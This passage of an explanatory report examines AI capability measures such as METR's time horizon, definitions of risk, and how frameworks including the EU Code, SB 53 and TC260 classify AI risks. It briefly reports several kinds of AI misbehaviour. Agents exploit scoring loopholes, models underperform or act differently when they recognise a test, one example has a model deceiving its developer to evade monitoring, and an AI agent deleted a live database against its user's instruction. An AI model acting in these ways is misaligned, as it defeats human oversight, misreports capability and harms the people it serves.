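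The UN Panel does not give a success rate for its doubling times. Its chart extends to four hours, which fits the 50% curve, since at 80% the leading systems had only reached about half an hour a few months earlier. Newer figures come from METR's update of 20 November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months, or about tenfold a year. The article does not give a success rate either, but it is probably 50%, which METR has normally used for its headline figures.

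| Figure | Where it appears | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| About half an hour | Bengio and colleagues | 80% |
| Just over two hours | Bengio and colleagues | 50% |
| Doubling every 6.6 months, later every 4.6 | UN Panel | Not stated, but the chart fits 50% |
| About 12 hours | METR, quoted by Metavert | 50% |
| About 1.5 hours | METR, quoted by Metavert | 80% |
| About a working week, doubling every 3.6 months | Faisal | Not stated, probably 50% |

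A panel that requires an 80% success rate will describe the same models as much less capable than one that requires 50%. Both choices are valid because different uses need different success rates. An employer who wants to leave an agent alone needs a high rate, but a low one may be enough for an attacker who can try a hundred times. The report should state the chosen rate next to the capability figure and explain why it suits the question.

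### How far to trust the time horizon

Since May 2026, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the task set it was using at the time. The set had few long tasks, and the newest models succeeded at most of them, so very little data determined where the curve crossed 50%. Uncertainty was already large below 16 hours. The 12-hour estimate had a range of 5 to 61 hours.

The November update adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer. This should raise the ceiling, but *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's account of the update, says in its full title that these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure". Paying skilled people to spend weeks on a test task is expensive, and for the longest tasks METR has to rely more on estimates.

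Small samples were a problem at shorter task lengths too. *How to game the METR plot*, a critique of the measure, counts only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range where the leading models of 2025 fell. Because the task topics are public, a developer could train for them, even by accident.

The statistical method affects the results more when few tasks are hard enough for the newest models. When METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake in March, the 50% horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%, while those of earlier models changed less. In January, METR (2026) had cautioned that its margins of error were about a factor of two in each direction, and wider for the newest models. These margins are too wide to show whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best.

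Nguyen and Fithian question METR's assumption that each doubling of the time a task takes people makes it harder for AI by the same amount. They re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI models without this assumption and found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take people about 2 minutes and those that take about 30. A model's horizon can therefore go from 3 minutes to 30 with much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours requires, although both are tenfold increases. Outside the 2-to-30-minute range the assumption holds fairly well, and their estimates predicted results on unseen data better than METR's did.

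The trend is more reliable than any single estimate. When METR (2026) introduced a larger task set in January, the long-run doubling time barely changed, from 195.8 to 196.5 days. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were less stable; for instance, counting failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger engineers, a possible bias that remains untested. For now, a panel can put more weight on the direction and speed of change than on the number of hours.

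### From software tasks to other work

METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success. The human completion times come from people new to the project, so METR compares these people to a new hire or freelance contractor rather than an employee who knows the code. Most jobs also involve working with other people and pursuing goals that no program can score. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their results were substantially lower when people judged the whole piece of work than when an automatic check did.

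Horizons also differ between fields. They are similar in mathematics, but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which an agent operates a computer by looking at the screen. METR put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tasks in the November update that require judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. One likely reason is that reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. This also affects how to read the UN Panel's chart, which shows the Epoch index and the time horizon both speeding up in 2024. If developers improved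 mainly the skills that a computer can check, both measures would rise together whether or not other skills kept pace.

Data from inside AI companies also support this. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) reports that time horizons estimated from benchmarks at 80% success are 33 times as long as those from actual research work at OpenAI, and 41 times as long as those at Google. OpenAI's report *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them. The 50% horizon on real work was therefore probably a few hours, not a week.

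Naam's ratios probably overstate the gap, because he derived the benchmark side from Epoch index scores instead of measuring it. The companies' tasks may also be harder than METR's tasks of the same length, since the staff's times reflect their background knowledge. But these reasons don't easily explain a factor as large as 33. OpenAI's figures also show fast progress, with the success rate on those tasks doubling between March, when it was 23%, and October.

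### Human ability as a scale

*Introducing the OECD AI Capability Indicators* (2025) rates AI in nine areas, including language, social interaction, problem solving, creativity, vision and robotics. Each area has five levels, and the fifth corresponds to the full range of human ability. Experts assign the levels by comparing the available evidence, including benchmark results, with a written description of each level. They placed the leading systems of late 2024 at level 2 or 3 in every area.

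These indicators are easier for a minister to read than an index score of 174, and they show strengths and weaknesses separately. They also cover skills for which few good tests exist. But they depend heavily on expert judgement, and their five levels are too coarse to show a year of progress. Ratings based on systems from late 2024 are of little use for describing systems from late 2026.

Other researchers grade systems by how close they come to artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a scale in *Levels of AGI* (2023). An "emerging" system does about as well as an unskilled person or somewhat better. A "competent" one matches at least the median skilled adult, an "expert" one the top 10% and a "virtuoso" one the top 1%, while a "superhuman" one outperforms everybody. They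 grade breadth separately, so a chess program can be superhuman but narrow. At the time, they rated ChatGPT as "emerging" AGI. The scale is more useful than asking only whether a system is AGI, but it does not specify which tasks to include, and for most tasks nobody has tested enough skilled adults to know the median.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) gives a percentage instead. It takes ten broad abilities from a psychological theory of human intelligence, weights each at 10% and adds up the scores. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 less than 60%. Equal weights are simple, but adding up the scores treats a strength in one area as making up for a weakness in another. GPT-5 scored close to zero on storing new long-term memories. This lowers its total by only about 10 points, although an employee who forgot each day's work could not do most jobs.

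### Why tests understate or overstate capability

Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the difference between how AI systems perform in tests before release and how they perform in real use. They mostly describe systems that do better in tests than in practice, but tests can also underestimate how well a system will perform.

Tests understate capability when testers do not draw out the model's best performance. Researchers call drawing it out elicitation, which includes finding good prompts, giving the model suitable tools and allowing enough computation. METR tunes its setup on a small group of tasks before running the full set, partly to remove failures unrelated to ability. A testing team with two weeks and a fixed budget will still miss things that thousands of users find over the following year. Qiao and colleagues observe that progress increasingly comes from combining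 models with tools and environments, which makes an early test of the model alone even less complete.

One properly checked success shows that a system can do a task at least sometimes, but even a hundred failures do not prove that it cannot. Bengio and colleagues make the same point about potentially dangerous tasks, where results depend heavily on the examples and prompts that testers use. A panel should therefore write "testers did not find this capability using these methods" rather than "the model lacks this capability".

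If a benchmark's questions and answers were in a model's training data, the model may score well by repeating memorised answers, even if it cannot solve similar problems. Most developers do not track or disclose this contamination, according to Bengio and colleagues. Evaluators increasingly keep their questions private, which helps but prevents outsiders from checking the questions for mistakes.

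Scores also rise when an agent finds a loophole in the scoring program and passes without doing the task. According to Metavert, METR's reviewers rejected at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours. Without that review, they would have counted as successes.

Models that recognise a test are harder to deal with because they can distort the result in either direction. The UN Panel warns that a model could temporarily lower its score in a test for dangerous capabilities, with or without instructions to do so. In a test of propensity, a model might follow its safety rules only because the situation looks like a test. Bengio and colleagues say it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use.

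Adding more questions of the same kind does not solve this problem, because the model may recognise those too. The responses the UN Panel lists include monitoring models after release and examining what happens inside them. For example, researchers can train a classifier on a model's internal activity to estimate whether its answer is honest. Independent evaluators can do this with closed models only if developers give them deeper access than usual.

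## Defining risk and rating how serious it is

A capability test shows what an AI system can do. Before calling the result a risk, a panel has to work out whom the system could harm, how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. Researchers disagree about how to combine these answers, and Aven (2010) lists at least five definitions of risk. The definition a panel chooses affects which facts it needs.

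### Probability, severity and scenarios

In safety engineering, risk usually means the probability of harm combined with its severity. The EU's AI Act uses this definition, as the European Commission's *Article 3* page shows. The simplest way to combine the two is to multiply them, so a 1% yearly chance of losing €1 million gives an expected loss of €10,000 a year. Engineers often state risk in euros per year, according to TU Delft's textbook chapter *Definition of Risk*. This unit lets a government compare a cyberattack with a flood if it can express both losses in money.

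Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, objected that multiplying treats a rare disaster and a frequent small accident as the same thing. They defined risk as the answer to three questions:

1. What can happen?
2. How likely is it?
3. If it does happen, what are the consequences?

Each scenario s has a probability p and an amount of damage x, and the risk is the whole list of these triplets, R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}. Suppose that a country faces a 10% yearly chance of a $1 million loss, a 1% chance of a $100 million loss and a 0.1% chance of a $10 billion loss. The expected loss is $11.1 million a year, but this total doesn't show that about 90% of it comes from the rarest scenario. Kaplan and Garrick address this with a curve that shows the chance of losing at least a given amount. In this example, that chance is 11.1% for $1 million, 1.1% for $100 million and 0.1%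 for $10 billion.

Companies often use a broader definition from the standard ISO 31000. Its 2018 edition defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", which can be good or bad (quoted in *Risk*, a glossary entry from ERA, the EU's railway agency). A committee is reviewing a draft that will replace this edition, according to ISO's *Risk management* page. The definition is useful to a company because it covers missed opportunities as well as accidents. It is less useful to a public panel because it leaves open whose objectives count, so a developer could list "a competitor releases first" next to "our model helps somebody make a weapon".

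### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

The IPCC defines risk only in terms of bad outcomes, as the potential for adverse consequences for human or ecological systems (Reisinger, Howden and colleagues, 2020, *The concept of risk in the IPCC Sixth Assessment Report*). The risk from a changing climate depends on a hazard, on who or what is exposed to it, and on how vulnerable they are. In an example from Climate-ADAPT, a European website on adapting to climate change, drought is the hazard, farmland is exposed to it, and crops without irrigation are vulnerable.

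The same three terms apply to AI. If the hazard is malicious software written with AI, every hospital that runs the targeted program is exposed, and those without backups are the most vulnerable. Two countries can therefore face very different risks from the same models. Eleonore Fournier-Tombs of the UN University writes in The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* that a country with little AI adoption has little AI risk. That is true of faulty medical chatbots or biased hiring software, but not of attacks from abroad, because attackers can use AI against a hospital that doesn't use it.

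Victims can also share an exposure. Qiao and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, that a few suppliers provide most of the specialised chips, cloud services and pretrained models for generative AI. If many banks depend on one supplier for core activities, a single failure could hit them all at once, a risk that a panel assessing each bank separately would miss.

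Reisinger and colleagues also apply the word "risk" to responses to climate change, which may fail or do harm elsewhere. AI policy has similar risks. Bengio and colleagues warn that acting too early can entrench ineffective measures. An assessment that lists only the dangers of the technology makes every restriction appear to have no downsides.

### Hazards, incidents and disasters

The OECD paper *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) proposes common terms for harm that has happened and harm that could happen. It defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. This includes harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, and damage to property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an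 incident.

Suppose criminals use an AI agent to attack a hospital. If the hospital blocks the attack, the event is a near miss, which Perset and Aranda count as a hazard. If the attack disrupts the hospital's work, it is an incident, and if a patient dies as a result, it is a serious incident. The attack becomes a disaster if it disrupts a whole community and may exceed its ability to cope.

Kaplan and Garrick use "hazard" differently, to mean a source of danger. The ocean is a hazard whether or not anybody is on it, but the risk of crossing it is great in a rowboat and small in a liner. In this sense, a powerful model is a hazard as soon as it exists, and safeguards determine how much risk it poses.

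The OECD defines an incident broadly. Training a model on copyrighted material can count, even if nobody ever uses the model, and a company suffering damage to its reputation can count too. *Name it to tame it*, the OECD's introduction to the terms, explains that the wording leaves each country free to decide which incidents and hazards to address. This flexibility made agreement easier, but two countries can now report different totals for the same events.

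### From a capability to a risk

Reisinger and colleagues tell climate scientists not to write "flood risk" when they mean only that floods will become more frequent or intense. The term must also refer to consequences for people or ecosystems. By the same rule, a high score on a hacking test should not be called a cyber risk unless it is linked to such consequences.

A threat model provides the link. It is a step-by-step account of how a capability could lead to a particular harm. For ransomware, with which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment, it could look like this:

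1. Criminals obtain a capable model, either by getting around the safeguards of a commercial one or by downloading an open-weight one.
2. They choose targets and start their attempts.
3. An attempt gains a foothold in a victim's network, for example through a software flaw that nobody has patched.
4. The attackers reach valuable data.
5. They lock the data before anyone notices.
6. The victim has no usable backup, so it pays the ransom or loses business.

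Capability tests mostly cover steps 3 to 5. Qiao and colleagues report that frontier models have carried out multistep attacks on their own in practice networks without active defences, when testers gave them explicit instructions and network access. Models tested by July 2026 could not complete a whole attack independently against well-defended targets. The risk therefore also depends on how many real targets are well defended, which no test of a model can measure.

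This example uses invented numbers to show how the steps combine. Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year. Of these, 20% gain a foothold, 25% of those reach valuable data, and 40% of those lock it in time. The success rate is 0.20 × 0.25 × 0.40, or 2%, so 20 attacks succeed. At an average loss of $500,000 each, they cost $10 million a year.

AI then lets the criminals make three times as many attempts and raises the share that gains a foothold from 20% to 30%. Later, companies patch their software faster, which halves that share to 15%.

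| Situation | Attempts a year | Success rate | Successful attacks | Yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 1,000 | 2% | 20 | $10 million |
| With AI | 3,000 | 3% | 90 | $45 million |
| With AI and better patching | 3,000 | 1.5% | 45 | $22.5 million |

The extra attempts alone would raise the loss to $30 million, while the higher success rate alone would raise it to $15 million. A panel that looked only at capability tests would miss the larger effect, because the number of attempts depends on criminals' costs and motives. The later steps also limit how much AI help in step 3 can raise the success rate, which would reach only 10% even if every attempt gained a foothold.

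Reisinger and colleagues note that the IPCC generally assesses the additional risk from climate change, not the total risk to a system. An AI panel that followed this practice would report $35 million in the second situation, since criminals caused the first $10 million without AI.

### The numbers that assessors rarely have

Assessors rarely know any of the three inputs. Many failed attempts leave no public record, companies have reasons to keep their losses quiet, and victims often cannot tell whether the attacker used AI. Bengio and colleagues report that cases of scams, blackmail and similar crimes are well documented, but that systematic data on how common and severe they are remain limited.

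Uncertainty grows quickly when the inputs are multiplied. Suppose that with AI there are between 2,000 and 6,000 attempts a year, that between 2% and 6% succeed, and that each success costs between $200,000 and $1 million. The yearly loss could then be from $8 million to $360 million. The relative increase is easier to estimate. If AI doesn't change the average loss per successful attack, that loss cancels out, and AI multiplies the damage by between 2 and 18. A panel can then say with some confidence that AI makes the problem worse, but should not publish a dollar figure without its range.

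Qiao and colleagues use the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which collects media reports automatically. It recorded about 2,700 incidents and hazards in 2024, about 4,600 in 2025, and more than 4,600 in the first eight months of 2026, a pace of about 6,900 a year. Qiao and colleagues acknowledge that part of the increase may come from journalists paying more attention to AI or from changes in how the monitor collects reports. The totals also include near misses, so they are not counts of people harmed.

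The Bank of Korea directly measured a possible harm of AI, the loss of jobs among young people. Between June 2022 and June 2026, the number of employed people aged 15 to 29 fell by 285,000, and 268,000 of those jobs were in industries with high exposure to AI. Employment among people in their fifties rose in the same industries. The study could not separate AI's effect from other changes in hiring, so it does not show how many of the 268,000 jobs were lost because of AI.

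A controlled experiment can establish the cause. In the school trial in Türkiye, students who had practised with a standard chatbot later scored about 17% lower in an exam than students who had never had AI tools. This is much better evidence that AI caused the harm, but the trial covered only one subject and one kind of school.

None of these three figures is a probability of future harm. To give a wider view of possible outcomes, Bengio and colleagues presented scenarios and forecasts based on research by the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute. In a foreword to their report, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, still calls global frameworks for managing AI risk immature, with "limited quantitative benchmarks".

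### How the World Internet Conference report rates risks

Qiao and colleagues rate risks in words, writing a short description of the evidence and another of the severity for each of five areas. They use model evaluations as evidence of dangerous capabilities, incident records as evidence of actual harm, and expert judgement for long-term and high-impact risks.

They conclude that the three most pressing areas are misuse and crime, damage to the reliability of information, and failures in critical systems. People have already suffered considerable harm in all three. The effects on work, education and society are building up more slowly. Catastrophic risks could have the worst consequences, but the evidence for them comes mainly from capability tests and expert assessments. "Most pressing" in this report therefore means most visible now, not potentially most damaging.

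To decide how to respond, Qiao and colleagues use two dimensions. Urgency depends on how much harm is already occurring, how fast it spreads and how long people have to intervene. Potential consequences depend on how far the harm could reach, how long it would last and whether anyone could reverse it. Together these give four typical situations:

| Urgency | Potential consequences | Priority | Typical measures |
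|---|---|---|---|
| High | Mostly local | Rapid response | Report cases, coordinate between platforms, warn and help victims |
| Lower, with effects building up | Widespread | Long-term monitoring | Track affected groups, adjust training and teaching |
| High | Widespread and hard to reverse | Safeguards before deployment | Test for dangerous capabilities, restrict or postpone release, keep a way to intervene |
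| Lower | Local and easy to correct | Routine management | Human review, user feedback, periodic checks |

The method's main strength is that it rates situations instead of whole areas. A fake video of a celebrity and a fake video released the night before an election both damage the reliability of information, but the second leaves hardly any time to respond. A situation can also move to another row as models spread or safeguards improve.

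Neither of the two dimensions measures probability separately. The frequency of existing harm serves as a proxy, which works for fraud but not for an event that has never happened. Such an event can count as urgent only if it would spread fast or leave little time to act. Qiao and colleagues consider the likelihood of catastrophe uncertain, but they still want developers to approach work that could lead to superintelligence carefully until its safety and controllability are established.

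The severity descriptions are also less consistent than the two dimensions. The severity entry for misuse and crime mentions "substantial actual harm" and then the rapid rise in incidents, which concerns frequency. This would make it hard to compare a thousand small frauds with one attack on a power grid.

Qiao and colleagues set no numerical thresholds for urgency or consequences. This avoids false precision, but two careful teams could rate the same situation differently, and readers of next year's report will find it hard to tell whether a risk has grown or the writers' judgment has changed. Fournier-Tombs asks the UN Panel for a method it can repeat every year, since otherwise nobody can tell whether AI policy is working. She points to the UN's monitoring of food insecurity, which uses a five-level scale and can trigger intervention once a country crosses a set level. AI assessors have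 nothing as easy to measure as hunger, so they would probably need a separate scale for each kind of harm.

### Laws that put a number on catastrophe

Legislators have been more willing to set numbers, at least for severity. California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to a very large loss in a single incident. The loss must be the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the model must also do one of the following:

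- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

The law puts no number on likelihood. Lawyers could argue for a long time about whether a one-in-10,000 chance is "material".

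The words "single incident" exclude a lot of harm. If the invented ransomware wave grew a hundredfold, it would cost $4.5 billion a year, but each attack would still cost $500,000, so none would come near the threshold. The attacks would also be excluded because criminals direct them, and this part of the law covers only cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight. A risk assessment limited to California's definition would leave out most fraud and all slow damage to jobs or education.

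SB 53 also excludes information that is publicly available in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model. This resembles the IPCC's focus on additional risk, because a model adds little danger by repeating what people can already find elsewhere. Some events count as critical safety incidents before anybody is hurt. One example, which the OECD would call a hazard, is a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

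The threshold of 50 people is a political choice. An earlier version of the bill set it at 100, according to an analysis by the California Assembly. New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, originally set its threshold at death or serious injury of 100 or more people, and legislators later changed this to more than 50, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). A federal proposal from July 2026, the FRONTIER Act, also uses 50 people and $1 billion, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026). The shared figures make compliance simpler for companies, but they do not show that three groups of experts independently found the point at which harm becomes catastrophic.

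European law is broader. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by a Washington think tank, notes that the EU also considers disrupted infrastructure, violations of rights and environmental harm. The AI Act's definition of systemic risk sets no threshold for deaths or dollars, and its separate definition of a serious incident includes serious harm to a single person's health. The EU wants to learn about individual failures, whereas California's definition is meant to single out extreme ones.

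### When nobody can estimate the probability

Better records would improve the estimates for ransomware, but nobody can collect records of how often AI systems permanently escape human control or how often terrorists cause a pandemic with AI's help. Experts disagree about whether a panel should give probabilities for such events.

To argue for using numbers, Kaplan and Garrick distinguish frequency, the result of repeated trials, from probability, a measure of how confident somebody is. In their lottery example, giving an event a probability of 0.632 means being as confident of it as of drawing a coupon numbered 632 or lower from a basket of 1,000 numbered coupons. Aven, in another paper from 2010, also treats the probabilities of unique events as subjective. Kaplan and Garrick see probability as the tool for handling a lack of data, so having little data is no reason to avoid it.

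Kaplan and Garrick also answer the objection that no list of scenarios is ever complete. Critics of a nuclear reactor safety study had said they worried less about the accidents it listed than about those nobody had thought of. Kaplan and Garrick accept the point but reply that it applies equally to whatever people would build instead of reactors. They suggest adding a category for all other scenarios and basing its probability on the evidence, including the fact that none of them has happened yet.

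That last piece of evidence is weak for a technology that changes every few months. Laplace's rule, a standard formula for events that have not yet occurred, gives a chance of 1 in n + 2 for the next year after n uneventful years, or 20% after three years. That figure reflects the formula's starting assumption much more than anything about AI, and a different assumption would give a tiny number. The critics of numbers have a good argument here, because once a figure like 20% is in a summary, readers may treat it as a measurement.

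As a compromise, the IPCC guidance by Reisinger and colleagues lets authors leave a risk unquantified but requires them to describe the nature and degree of the uncertainty. They should also say how severe and how reversible the consequences would be, and how the risk compares with those of other courses of action. This is more demanding than writing "the likelihood is unknown", because authors must explain what they would need to know.

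A panel can also ask how high the probability would have to be to justify a measure. Suppose a safeguard costs $10 million a year and is meant to prevent a $45 billion catastrophe. On expected loss alone, it pays for itself if it lowers the yearly probability by more than 1 in 4,500. Experts who cannot agree on the probability may still agree on whether the reduction exceeds 1 in 4,500.

This calculation stops being useful when the possible loss is human extinction. If the loss is treated as unlimited, any reduction in its probability justifies any sacrifice, and the same reasoning can support opposite policies if someone can imagine a catastrophe for each. Reisinger and colleagues warn that not every potential for harm should be called a risk. They note that leaving the house could always end badly, but in normal times nobody calls it a risk that needs managing. A panel that includes extinction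 should therefore give a threat model for it and say which steps in that model have evidence.

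## Sorting risks into categories

Once a panel has defined risk, it usually has far more risks than it can discuss one by one. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), an MIT database, lists 1,725 entries from 74 published frameworks in its current version, dated March 2026. Reports therefore group risks, and the grouping affects which risks readers see side by side and which they have to search for.

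### Five ways to sort

Suppose criminals use an AI agent to lock a hospital's files, and the hospital has to postpone operations. This is malicious use if risks are sorted by cause, and financial loss and physical harm if they are sorted by kind of harm. It also belongs under cyberattack skills (the capability), healthcare (the sector) and patients (the people harmed). All five classifications are correct, but they help with different decisions.

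Sorting risks by cause shows what kind of prevention could work. Policing and safeguards against misuse can help stop criminals, while a program that recommends wrong doses needs better engineering. Slattery and colleagues classify cause by whether a person or an AI system caused the risk, whether the outcome was intentional, and whether the risk arose before or after deployment. But sorting by cause doesn't show how bad the harm is, and the cause is often unclear. About 21% of the coded risks fell under "Other", because the original framework did not name a cause or because people and AI produced the risk together.

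Sorting risks by kind of harm suits courts and insurers, who need to know what the victims lost. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Harm Taxonomy* lists 13 kinds of harm, including physical harm, property damage and financial loss, and rates each on five levels from negligible to catastrophic. Sorting this way is less useful for prevention because the same harm can have different causes. For example, a patient's medical record can be leaked by a thief or by a software fault. The taxonomy also rates one incident at a time, so it misses harms that build up over many events, such as job losses.

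AI companies often sort risks by capability. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm without further safeguards. A developer can test for these levels before release, when there is no data yet on actual harm. However, many harms require little capability. A cheap voice generator is enough for a scam, and some accidents happen because a system is not capable enough, as when a chatbot overlooks the symptoms of a heart attack.

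Sorting risks by sector shows which regulator is responsible. It works best for systems with a single use. A fault in a widely used general-purpose model would appear as separate problems in banks, schools and hospitals, and possibly no one would examine the model itself.

Sorting risks by who is harmed shows differences that totals hide. The UN Panel reports that the vast majority of people targeted in deepfake pornography are women, and that an estimated 1.2 million children in 11 countries of the global South have had their images turned into sexualised deepfakes. A simpler US government framework distinguishes harm to people, to an organisation and to an ecosystem, according to The Global Observatory. The drawback of sorting this way is that one cause appears in several categories. An image generator can harm a child, a politician and an illustrator, and a reader may not notice that the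 same safeguard would help two of them.

The UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI, which recommended creating the UN Panel, took this last approach in *Governing AI for Humanity* (September 2024). It grouped risks by who or what is vulnerable: individuals, politics and society, the economy, and the environment. Policymakers could then start from the people and institutions they are responsible for, without first having to understand the technology.

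The body also surveyed nearly 350 experts, and about seven in ten were concerned or very concerned that harms from AI would become substantially more serious or widespread within 18 months. The survey measured how worried experts were, not how likely they thought each harm was. The UN Panel did not keep the vulnerability scheme.

### The schemes in use

Two further schemes come from governments. China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, updates its framework every year and released *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) on 14 September. The framework is guidance rather than law, but Wen Yuheng, a law professor quoted in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), a Chinese news report, expects regulators to judge companies against it.

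The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security names four risks that providers of the most capable models must always assess, and they must also look for others.

| Scheme | Main basis | Categories |
|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues | Cause, except for the last category | Malicious use; malfunctions; systemic risks |
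| UN Panel | Subject area, covering benefits as well as risks | AI science; societal applications; the economy; security, systems and environment; human rights, information and democracy; culture, individual flourishing, autonomy and child safety; management, governance and reliability |
| Qiao and colleagues | Area of impact | Misuse and crime; information integrity; critical systems; social cognition and structure; catastrophic and existential risks |
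| TC260 | Where the risk originates | Endogenous (in the technology); application (in its use); derivative (in its wider effects) |
| EU Code of Practice | Severe harm that the most capable models could cause | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; cyber offence; harmful manipulation |
| Slattery and colleagues, causal taxonomy (1,480 of 1,725 entries coded, or 86%) | Cause | Who or what caused it; intent; timing |
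| Slattery and colleagues, domain taxonomy (1,506 entries coded, or 87%) | Mostly kind of harm | Discrimination and toxicity; privacy and security; misinformation; malicious actors and misuse; human-computer interaction; socioeconomic and environmental harm; AI system safety, failures and limitations |

Few of these schemes sort risks on a single basis. Qiao and colleagues say they sort by impact, but they define misuse and crime by the offender's intent and catastrophic risks by severity. A fake video made to swindle pensioners therefore fits both misuse and information integrity. Qiao and colleagues acknowledge that "a single incident often involves risks in several areas" and recommend using the categories to identify an incident's main impact.

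The UN Panel's domains cover benefits as well as risks, so they are not risk categories. The domain on societal applications mostly describes benefits, while the one on security is almost entirely about dangers. This mixture follows from the Panel's mandate. A health minister can find the benefits and harms of medical AI in one place, but anyone who wants a list of the risks has to assemble it from seven domains.

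TC260's framework defines endogenous risks as technical defects or weaknesses in models, algorithms, data and computing facilities. But it also includes in this category the risk that "individual countries" use export controls to cut off the supply of chips and software. Export controls can harm a developer, but they are government policy, not a defect in the technology. Their placement here probably reflects China's position in a trade dispute more than the framework's own definition.

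Different frameworks also group the same risk with very different ones. Bengio and colleagues place loss of control under malfunctions, next to unreliable answers. Qiao and colleagues classify it as a catastrophic risk, and the EU's Code lists it with weapons of mass destruction. TC260 splits it between two categories. It classifies the possibility that AI escapes human control as a derivative risk, together with effects on culture and the natural environment, but a model's refusal to follow a user's instructions as an endogenous risk.

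Frameworks differ just as much in where they place bias. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, has malicious use and malfunctions as two of its three areas, much like Bengio and colleagues, and counts biased training data as a malfunction. Slattery and colleagues give discrimination its own domain. The UN Panel discusses bias both as a failure to align AI with human values, where an engineer would look for it, and as a violation of the right to non-discrimination, where a lawyer would.

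### The two meanings of "systemic risk"

Bengio and colleagues use "systemic risks" to mean the effects of widespread deployment on society. The two covered in their 2026 report are the impact on labour markets and risks to human autonomy. Millions of people using ordinary systems every day may be enough to cause these effects, even if no single model is especially dangerous.

The EU AI Act uses "systemic risk" in a different sense. It defines the term as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The risk must be able to spread at scale and must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of negative effects on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Under this definition, the risk comes from the most capable models, and a single model could be enough to create it.

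Bengio and colleagues discuss all four of the risks in the EU's Code, but they place weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation under malicious use and loss of control under malfunctions, rather than calling any of them systemic. Neither of their two systemic risks is among the Code's four, although a provider could identify one of them as an additional risk to society as a whole.

The term "systemic risks" can mislead readers because its meaning varies between documents. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for AI companies that draws mainly on the EU's Code, is for a developer that wants to address "potential catastrophic risks". In one version of the template, the developer commits to "evaluating and mitigating systemic risks" from its models. A labour minister who knows the term from Bengio and colleagues might conclude that a company using this wording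 has studied how its models affect jobs, when it may have tested only for help with weapons or cyberattacks, for manipulation and for loss of control.

A model can be legally classified as a "model with systemic risk" because of its training compute alone, even if nobody has found it to be unsafe. The phrase can mislead readers because it sounds like the result of a safety test.

Other authors use "systemic" in further senses. The UN Panel calls sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter users and agree with them, "a systemic risk with documented consequences". It also uses the word for miscoordination, conflict and collusion between interacting AI agents. TC260 uses it for a failure that spreads from one robot to a whole group, such as in an automated warehouse. This is close to the older meaning in finance, where the collapse of one bank brings down others. In a report for readers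 from several fields, "risks from widespread use" or "systemic risk as defined in EU law" would be clearer.

### Two incidents in every scheme

In July 2025, an AI agent on an online coding platform deleted a company's live business database, although the user had asked it to pause changes to the code. According to Qiao and colleagues, the platform then urgently introduced safeguards, including separate databases for development and live use.

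The other case is a series of frauds that the FBI has recorded since April 2025, in which attackers use AI-generated voices to impersonate senior US officials. They try to win the victim's trust and then gain access to accounts, sensitive information or money.

The placements below follow from each scheme's definitions.

| Scheme | Deleted database | Cloned voices |
|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues | Malfunctions | Malicious use |
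| UN Panel | Two domains: security, and management and reliability | Two domains: security, and information and democracy |
| Qiao and colleagues | None on a strict reading; critical systems on a loose one | Misuse and crime, but also information integrity |
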